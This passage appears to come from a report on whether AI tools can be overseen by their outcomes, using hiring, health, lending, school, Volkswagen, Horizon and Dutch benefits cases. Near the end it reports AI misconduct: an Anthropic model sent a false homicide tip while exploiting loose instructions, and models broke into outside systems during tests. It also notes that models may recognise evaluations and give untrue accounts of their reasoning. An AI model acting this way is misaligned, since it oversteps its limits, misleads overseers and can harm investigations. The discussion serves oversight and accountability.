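Overall results can hide a harm even when they arrive on time. Suppose an AI tool makes a prediction about each of 1,000 pupils, and an update raises its accuracy from 90% to 92% for 900 of them but lowers it from 90% to 72% for the other 100. Mistakes fall from 90 to 72 in the large group and rise from 10 to 28 in the small one, so the total stays at 100. A head teacher who checks only the overall figure will think nothing has changed, although pupils in the small group are now nearly three times as likely as before to get a wrong prediction.

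Splitting the results by group reveals this if the group is big enough. An 18-point fall is obvious among 100 pupils, but among ten it could easily be bad luck. Knowing which split to make is harder. If the 100 pupils are recent arrivals, comparing boys with girls probably won't reveal the fall. If a school records six characteristics with three possible values each, there are 729 possible combinations, which average fewer than two pupils each. And if the school tests twenty splits where there is no harm to find, at the usual 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm.

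### Job seekers in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an agency analyst turns it into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit published in August, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy through this process, from September 2017 to September 2022.

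Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. The shortlists were less even when the audit separated them by type of job. The table shows the women's rate divided by the men's, which is the "impact ratio" used in New York's hiring law. The customary warning level is 0.8.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
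|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pays €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pays over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were therefore at a disadvantage mainly in the better jobs. The shortlisting gap was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Women's profiles also went to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average. This salary gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so it did not arise simply because women look for work in worse-paid sectors.

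Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, against 11.89% of men, and sent no non-binary candidates to an employer. Galdón-Clavell calls this result indicative because it rests on a sample of 285, which means about ten shortlistings. If the 285 are pairings rather than people, as the totals for men and women suggest, they may come from far fewer people. The audit treats the gap between Spanish candidates (10.27% shortlisted) and candidates from other EU countries (5.80%) with the same caution, because it had no data on language skills. Nobody over 55 appeared in the dataset, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset.

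The audit had no information on qualifications or experience, so it can't show that equally suitable women did worse. Its significance tests also probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the same candidate can appear in many pairings. But the reassuring evidence of equal hiring may be patchier than the evidence of unequal shortlisting, because the agency doesn't systematically find out what happens after it hands over a shortlist.

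Galdón-Clavell presents the case as a warning against audits that look only at a model. But the share of women among those hired is an outcome, and an inspectorate would probably ask for it first. Finer outcome data was enough to reveal the disparities here, but not to explain them. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords the analysts used, and the vendor kept its matching and ranking method secret from the agency and the auditors. Finding out whether the bias came from the ranking or from the analysts' searches would require search logs and access to the platform.

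The audit concludes that regulators should judge outcomes in the setting where an organisation uses the system, without prescribing a fixed audit procedure. Organisations would have to justify their methods, benchmarks and monitoring, and public agencies would insist on access to documentation and data before buying. This is sensible, but an agency that can choose its own benchmark might well choose the share of women among those hired, so a regulator would have to require at least some of the breakdowns.

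Galdón-Clavell also wants continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which carries out audits of this kind and would presumably gain from more of them, but the Barcelona figures support the idea, because an audit in either 2017 or 2022 would have given a misleading picture of the other year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, but that alone would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points.

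### Cost in place of need

Comparing groups doesn't help if the organisation measures the wrong thing. Many American hospitals offer extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. They choose these patients using commercial software that predicts how much each person's care will cost next year, on the assumption that the sickest people cost the most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

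An inspector who compared predicted with actual costs would have found the software fair. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care and perhaps also because of distrust or discrimination. The software correctly predicted this lower spending, and so ranked Black patients as less in need than equally sick White patients.

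Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

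The researchers could detect this because they were able to link the scores to diagnoses and blood tests. More detailed cost data would never have exposed it. Examining the system would have been quicker, since anyone who read that the software predicted cost could have asked who gets less care than they need. But the reader would have to think of that question, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model. A newer statistical method can compare possible prediction targets with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test of it on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records. However, the method requires the hospital to have already recorded an alternative to cost.

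The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

After the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. When the study came out, the company had said that the model was highly predictive of cost and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most. But nobody had disputed the accuracy of the cost predictions, and the hospital's doctors had corrected very little of the bias.

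In 2024 the US health department (HHS) adopted a rule that forbids discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* explains that healthcare organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools. They had until May 2025 to comply, though by then it was unclear how far HHS meant to enforce the rule. A court later struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remain.

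### Applicants whom the lender refused

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose the imaginary lender's model starts refusing everyone with less than two years of credit history in the UK. Most of them would have repaid and a few would have defaulted. The lender's default rate falls and its remaining borrowers are content, but the people it wrongly turned away have no repayment record to show the mistake.

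The group with no recorded outcomes can be much larger than the group with them. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses records from the American lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and refused 337,277 applications. LendingClub could therefore learn how a loan turned out for only about one in seven applications.

A German bank that received 9,780 applications accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers (4.2%) defaulted. If none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all applicants would have been 1.7%. If all of them would have, it would have been 61%. Counting more accepted borrowers does nothing to narrow that range. An analyst has to assume something about the people the bank turned away, and Mansouri makes the assumption explicit with a number, Γ. It limits how far the odds of default can differ between refused and accepted applicants who look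 alike on paper. If p is the default rate among those accepted, the rate among those refused lies between

p ÷ (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp ÷ (1 − p + Γp)

Applying this roughly to the whole German bank, with p at 4.2%, gives a range of 2.2% to 8.1% for a Γ of 2 and 0.9% to 18% for a Γ of 5. The bank's records don't show which Γ is right. The bank refused the people it thought riskiest, so the upper part of the range seems more likely, but that reasoning relies on the scorecard that the analyst is trying to check.

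Lenders have long used statistical corrections called "reject inference" to account for the unknown repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to this German dataset and concludes that the data do not identify what the correction is supposed to correct. Its author also worked on the earlier analysis that applied the correction, which makes the conclusion more persuasive.

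A supervisor can still compare how often a lender accepts different groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this comparison needs no repayment data, while several other measures of fairness do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers found that evaluations based only on accepted borrowers systematically misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for applicants as a whole.

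Black-box testing helps with part of this. A tester could add two years of credit history to an invented applicant's file and see the refusal become an offer, but that wouldn't show whether real people with short histories repay. To find out, someone has to obtain some of the missing outcomes, for instance by having the lender approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. That costs money and leaves some people with debts they can't pay.

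Choosing the cases well can reduce the number needed. Mansouri took loans with known results and hid some of the results. Revealing the most informative 16% or so removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

### Forecasts that come true

An outcome can also be misleading because the prediction helped to cause it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to people near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. It then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so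 the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

The invented figures below show how this looks in the results, with 100 patients of each kind. The last row gives the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

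| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 25 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more people die, and the model appears to have improved. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would be pleased.

Comparing the forecasts with actual survival would reveal a problem in this example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 25% did. But a common response to inaccurate forecasts is to retrain the model on recent patients. The new version would predict 25%, which would be correct as long as the hospital withheld the treatment.

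Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's forecasts match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed treatment in any way that matters to patients. Accuracy can therefore fall because a model is helping patients. If doctors treat the people a model flags as likely to have heart attacks, fewer of them will have one, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. A regulator that required stable accuracy might force a hospital to withdraw a tool that was saving lives. The proofs cover a very simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The researchers tested the idea with simulations and used no patient data.

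*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses a more realistic case, in which doctors predict a poor outcome for coma patients and withdraw life support because of it. The patients then die, so the prediction looks correct whether or not it was. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to ration ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors stop offering ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because the model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival, they won't find out when better equipment improves those patients' chances.

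Comparing survival for each type of tumour before and after the model arrived would reveal the harm at the imaginary cancer centre, although something else might have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to a random group of clinicians and compares their patients with those of the other clinicians. In coma care there may be no earlier period to compare with, and withholding a forecast from some doctors wouldn't stop them making their own. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody could observe. These guesses are weak evidence, but they may be the best available.

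An audit of the software would find little wrong with the cancer model, because it predicts survival correctly. An inspector would learn more by asking what doctors do with a bad forecast and whether anyone has checked that the treatment they withhold would not help. The same applies when a tool predicts that a pupil will fail and the school moves her to a class that doesn't cover the harder material.

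### Corrections that nobody counts

When staff correct an AI tool's errors, they can hide how often it makes them. Suppose a tool summarises 1,000 child protection meetings and leaves something important out of 100. The meeting chairs catch 80 of the omissions, so 20 faulty summaries reach the files. A manager who samples the files finds an error rate of 2% and thinks the tool is excellent. If the chairs' workload then doubles and they catch only 40 omissions, the number of faulty summaries in the files triples to 60, although the tool hasn't changed. If the manager drops the checks because the error rate was low, all 100 faulty summaries reach the files.

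There is good evidence that child protection staff do correct a tool's mistakes. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20. The worker then decides whether to send the case for investigation, but needs a supervisor's approval to reject the highest-risk cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when a technical fault fed the tool wrong information, such as a zero in place of a family's actual record. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had information to check the score against. But many of the errors were small, so the study doesn't show that staff could make up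 for a badly broken tool.

The doctors in the health-cost case did much worse. Of the flagged patients they chose to enrol, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. A hotline worker can check a zero against the file, but a doctor who sees one reasonable-looking score has no way to notice that the scores are too low for Black patients in general.

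*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen those alerts one patient at a time. They presumably found many of the missed cases themselves. If so, the hospitals' sepsis figures would have reflected the doctors' skill more than the model's accuracy.

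Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that people rely on a tool more when they are short of time or the task is complex, and less after seeing it repeat a mistake. A tool that is usually right could therefore be risky when it is wrong, because staff have had little reason to stay alert and may not correct it.

A record of the tool's original output can distinguish a good tool from a poor one used by careful staff, which better data on final outcomes can't do. If the local authority keeps both the AI's draft and the version the chair approved, an inspector can count the corrections in an hour. The authority can also monitor whether corrections become rarer because the tool has improved or because people have stopped reading the drafts. Running old meetings through the tool and comparing the results with the chairs' notes would also work.

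### Schools that manage the measure

All of these harms can happen without anyone trying to hide them. But when an organisation's reputation or funding depends on a number, some people will find ways to raise the number without improving the work it measures. This has happened in schools for decades.

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched for cheating in Chicago schools by looking for classes whose test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils had given suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. In 2002, the city retested some classes under close supervision. The suspected classes lost much of their apparent gain, while other classes that had improved kept theirs.

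Most gaming is less blatant. Until 2016, the main measure of an English secondary school was the share of pupils who got at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, including English and maths. A school gained nothing on that measure by helping a pupil from an E to a D or from a B to an A, so it had reason to concentrate on pupils near the C/D borderline. An AI tool that predicts grades would make those pupils much easier to find. The government replaced the measure with one that counts progress at every level.

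A school can also improve its average by losing pupils who are likely to do badly. Ofsted calls this "off-rolling" when the school acts mainly in its own interests. It found that in 2016–17 about 19,000 pupils left their school between Year 10 and Year 11, the last two years before GCSEs, and that around half did not reappear at another state school. Many will have moved abroad, switched to private schools or chosen home education, so the departures are a reason to ask questions but do not prove off-rolling.

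More detailed outcome data is quite effective here. Individual answers exposed the cheating in Chicago, and records that follow each child between schools expose unusual departures. Examining the software would help if the school had configured a tool to rank pupils by their distance from a grade boundary, because the settings would show what the school was trying to improve. It would not reveal whether a teacher had changed pupils' answers by hand.

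### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Testing the product does not fully prevent gaming, because a manufacturer can game the test. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position is useful because a car is probably in a laboratory if its wheels are turning but its steering wheel stays still.

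The EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, and manufacturers had to test some cars already in use. Neither programme had revealed a problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, then paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on the road as well as in the laboratory. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by California's air regulator, CARB, credits their work with prompting the official investigation. After the two regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 what it had done.

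This case supports measurement in real use over laboratory tests, but it gives little support to overseeing systems by their effects alone. Nitrogen oxides contribute to air pollution that damages people's health, yet no regulator could have worked out which cars were responsible from even detailed figures on hospital admissions for asthma. The researchers succeeded by attaching instruments to particular cars and driving them. Reading the engine software could also have exposed the deception, because the code contained instructions for recognising a test, but an inspector would have needed access to it and a reason to look.

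A supervisor could copy the road test by putting the same invented applicants through a lender's official test account and, without warning the lender, through the website that ordinary customers use. This would check whether the test account is treated differently. The lender could deliberately give it a fairer version of its loan model, and the most advanced AI models can sometimes recognise an evaluation without being programmed to. If the website charges the applicants more, the lender would need to explain why.

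## When harm appears, can it be traced to the AI?

A supervisor may notice that older borrowers pay more for their loans without knowing whether the cause is the pricing model, an error in the credit files or the staff who approve exceptions. She can order refunds anyway, but the overcharging will continue until the lender fixes the cause. If the lender retrains the model when the credit files are at fault, next year's borrowers will overpay too. A wrong diagnosis may also put the blame on someone innocent.

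### Five things an investigator needs to know

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung waits five hours for a radiologist to look at her X-ray, in a hospital where software puts the most urgent images at the top of the list. To find out whether the software caused the delay, an investigator has to establish:

- whether the software scored this image at all, since it may have been offline that afternoon
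- which version was running
- what score it gave, and where that put the image on the list
- what the radiologist did, because she may not have followed the list
- what would have happened without the software

Somebody can record the first four at the time. The last never happened, so the investigator has to estimate it. If the hospital used to read images in order of arrival, and 40 images were ahead of hers, each taking seven minutes to read, the patient would have waited four hours and 40 minutes anyway. The software failed to help her, but it added only 20 minutes to her wait.

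Investigators often lack even the facts that could have been recorded. For instance, more than a third of the American reports on AI medical devices contained too little information to judge whether the AI was involved.

### Estimating the effect from outside

An analyst can estimate a tool's average effect without opening it, provided she knows who used it and when. Take the reading tool that matches every text to a pupil's reading age, and suppose these are the shares of pupils who fell behind:

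| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that bought the tool | 5.0% | 6.4% | +1.4 points |
| Schools that didn't | 5.6% | 6.0% | +0.4 points |

The simplest method is to compare the two groups in the second year, which puts the harm at 0.4 points. This assumes that the groups would have had the same results without the tool, but the schools that bought it started out 0.6 points better. Assigning the tool at random, as the maths experiment in Turkey did, makes the assumption much safer, but schools normally choose their own software.

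Results in the schools that bought the tool worsened by 1.4 points compared with their own past results. Attributing that whole change to the tool assumes nothing else changed, but results also got worse in schools without it, perhaps because the test was harder. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same weakness because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group combines the two:

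effect = (6.4 − 5.0) − (6.0 − 5.6) = 1.0 point

Economists call this "difference-in-differences". The schools can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their results would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If schools bought it because their pupils' reading was already getting worse, the estimate will count some of that decline as an effect of the tool. The analyst can check whether the two groups' results moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

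A staggered introduction gives the analyst several comparisons. Suppose a school group introduces the tool in a third of its schools in September, another third in January and the rest in April. If reading gets worse in each third soon after its start date, a hard test or a flu outbreak is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to coincide with all three start dates. The method assumes that the start dates are unrelated to how the schools would otherwise have done. This holds if the dates are drawn by lot, but may not if the keenest schools go first.

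The analyst should also compare schools that have just started using the tool only with schools that are still waiting for it. Suppose the harm to reading scores is 1 point in a school's first term with the tool and 3 points in its second. Between the autumn and spring terms, scores fall by 2 points in the schools that started in September and by 1 point in those that started in January. An analyst who used the September schools as controls for the January schools would wrongly conclude that the tool had improved reading by a point.

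All these methods estimate the effect of the tool together with the way staff use it, averaged over many pupils. They can't identify which pupils it harmed. If 60 pupils in a school fall behind instead of 50, the chance that the tool was responsible for any one of the 60 is

(60 − 50) ÷ 60 = 1 in 6

assuming that it didn't also save some pupils from falling behind. An English civil court normally asks whether the cause was more likely than not, so on these figures alone no family could win, although the tool had harmed ten children. The number who fell behind would have to more than double before the odds favoured any individual family. A regulator can act on the average, which is a real advantage of public oversight over leaving people to sue.

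### Horizon

The best-known British case of misplaced blame involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office installed Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches between about September 1999 and early 2002. Bugs sometimes made the software record gains or losses that had never happened. A sub-postmaster, who runs a branch under contract, would count the cash and find it hundreds or thousands of pounds short of Horizon's figure. The Post Office treated the shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt, and often as a crime.

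The first volume of the public inquiry's report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of sub-postmasters, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, lacked the medical evidence for a definitive finding about those deaths but considered the connection a real possibility.

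The shortfalls were visible from the start, and sub-postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. Some Fujitsu employees had known before the rollout that it could produce false data. Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. So the information needed to trace the harm existed, but the sub-postmasters didn't have it.

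The outcomes also fitted the wrong explanation fairly well. Some shortfalls were genuine, since branch staff do make mistakes. Many sub-postmasters paid the missing money, which made the accounts balance again. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant immediate prison. Anyone judging by the guilty pleas would have concluded that the Post Office was prosecuting the right people.

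Better analysis of the outcomes might have raised the alarm. Horizon was introduced in stages, so for about two years somebody could have compared branches that had it with branches still waiting for it. The analyst would have needed to look at how widely discrepancies varied rather than at their average, because the software produced false gains as well as false losses. If one branch is wrongly £2,000 over and another wrongly £2,000 short, the average is zero. Even then, the Post Office could have replied that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper records had hidden, and somebody would have had to examine the system to settle the matter.

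The law made it harder for defendants to challenge computer evidence. Until April 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament abolished the requirement, courts presumed the computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce such evidence because Fujitsu kept the error records.

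About 555 claimants sued the Post Office in the High Court. In 2019, IT experts for both sides examined Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. That December, 20 years after the rollout began, the judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that Fujitsu staff had been able to change branch data remotely. The decisive evidence came largely from support records, which are a form of outside-the-box access.

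Even the judgment did not establish which shortfalls were false. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions without examining each case, and ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people. After so long, quashing them all was the fairest option available, but proper records from each branch would have made it unnecessary.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk-scoring model was one of several causes. The authority read the law so strictly that a family that couldn't document a small part of its childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, or several years'. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

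From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For some years, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little way to notice that citizenship had raised the score.

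It is hard to say how many families would have avoided harm without the model. Officials also chose groups to investigate on their own, sometimes by nationality, and some families were already in difficulty before the model existed. The repayment rule turned a small error into a ruinous debt. Under a milder rule, a high score might have led only to a request for receipts.

The Dutch data protection authority could reach a decision without that number. It examined which data the tax authority had used and for what purpose, and found in July 2020 that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches.

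A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the wider harm, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. A regulator can therefore hold an organisation responsible without calculating how much harm its model did, much as the Financial Conduct Authority can hold a senior manager to account for failing to take reasonable steps. But correcting the damage still requires knowing its causes. If the tax authority had removed citizenship from the model and kept the repayment rule, it would have continued to ruin families, but selected them differently.

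### A false tip in a spam folder

Sometimes the person or organisation affected has no reason to look for a cause. At 11:27pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip described a sighting of "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

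An Anthropic AI model sent police a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). No detective followed a false lead and nobody came under suspicion, so an inspector who judged the police by results would have found nothing. A detective who read the tip might have doubted it, but would have had no reason to suspect that an AI had written it.

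The tip came to light because Anthropic searched its own records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had been reviewing transcripts of old tests since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving supposedly lower-risk ones until last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October; Anthropic says 8 October. Officers then found the submission in their tip records and the email still in the spam folder. The police had held both all along but could not have understood their significance without Anthropic's records.

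On 9 October, Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which its models had exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on data. It said these cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but only because the police spam filter caught it. Anthropic also thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification.

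### What logs can supply, and who holds them

A log is an automatic record of what a system did and when. In Philadelphia, it identified the model, the instructions, the exact text and the time. For an AI tool in a school or hospital, the evidence is usually in several places:

| What the investigator needs | Where to look | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone used the tool | Login and billing records | User organisation and developer |
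| Which version was running | Release history | Developer |
| What it advised | Stored inputs and outputs | Often the developer |
| What the person did | Case notes, edits, phone records | User organisation |
| What would have happened otherwise | Comparison groups, or a rerun with a different input or version | Nobody, until someone does the analysis |

Keeping the records can be easy. The absence predictor at the imaginary school produces 1,000 scores a week, or about 39,000 in a school year, which would fit in one spreadsheet. If the school saved them with the version number and noted which families the tutors phoned, an inspector could follow any pupil's case from the score to the call. Record-keeping is harder for a tutoring chatbot, because its logs contain children's private conversations, which the school has good reason not to keep for long.

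An inspectorate can generally ask the school or hospital for the evidence it holds, but often has no power over the developer. There may also be several developers, because one company may train a model and others adapt it. Reed and colleagues note that a risk may arise only from the way a system's parts interact. Each company's log can then look normal. An investigator would have to match the logs by time and case number, which is possible only if the companies recorded both.

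Logs are also less useful for explaining why a language model did something. Reed and colleagues point out that such a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. An investigator can rely on the record of what the model received and sent, but should test the model's explanation, for instance by changing one part of the input and running the model again.

Even a developer with complete logs may struggle to find the relevant ones. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR,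 an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The company reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It found the police tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict that report, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in, but a regulator who asked only about break-ins would not have heard about it.

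Logs also have to be kept long enough for the harm to be discovered. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. That would have covered the 72 days in Philadelphia. But if the bank whose AI adviser sold savings products with heavy exit charges kept its logs for only six months, it would have deleted the record of the advice long before a customer discovered the charges two years later.

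## When are effects enough, and when must the system be examined?

The bank with the AI savings adviser would have to keep its logs for well over two years. A school whose teachers draft lessons with AI needs hardly any, because a mistake in a worksheet usually comes to light in the next lesson. How closely an inspectorate should look therefore depends on what the tool is for. Judging a tool by its effects alone is enough when the outcomes meet six conditions:

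- They are quick. They arrive before many more people have used the tool, and before the developer has replaced the version that caused them.
- They are frequent enough for someone to tell a harm from ordinary variation.
- They are visible for everyone the tool affects, including people the organisation turned away.
- Somebody can trace them to the tool.
- The organisation can reverse any harm or fully make up for it.
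- Somebody other than the organisation under inspection measures them.

The absence predictor at the imaginary school does fairly well on this test. The school knows by Friday who came in, the register covers every pupil, and most pupils can catch up on a missed week. But a tutor's phone call comes between the score and the outcome, which makes it hard to trace one to the other, and the school keeps its own register. There are also only fifteen or so recent arrivals, too few for their attendance to show much about the tool. An inspector could reasonably judge the tool by attendance for most pupils, and spend half an hour logged in to it to check how it treats the recent arrivals.

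Adding up passes and failures would be a mistake, because different failures need different remedies. Figures from more organisations can make up for rare outcomes, and saved records can make up for poor tracing. Neither remedy helps a lender find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a harm is irreversible, somebody has to test the tool before anyone relies on it, however good the later figures will be.

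The table applies the conditions to six uses. The entries are judgements, and a particular product could do better or worse.

| Use | Quick | Frequent | Visible for everyone | Traceable | Reversible | Measured by others | What to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson-planning assistant | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lessons and pupils' work |
| Summaries of child protection conferences | No | No | No | With saved drafts | No | No | A sample of summaries, against the notes |
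| Loan refusals | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | The model, with invented applicants |
| Hospital sepsis alerts | Yes | Yes | Mostly | With saved alerts | No | Partly | The tool before use, then its alerts |
| X-ray triage | Yes | Partly | Yes | With saved scores | No | Partly | Tests before sale, then scores against diagnoses |
| Agents that move customers' savings | Partly | Yes | Yes | With logs | Mostly | Partly | Account outcomes, the agent's limits, and many agents together |

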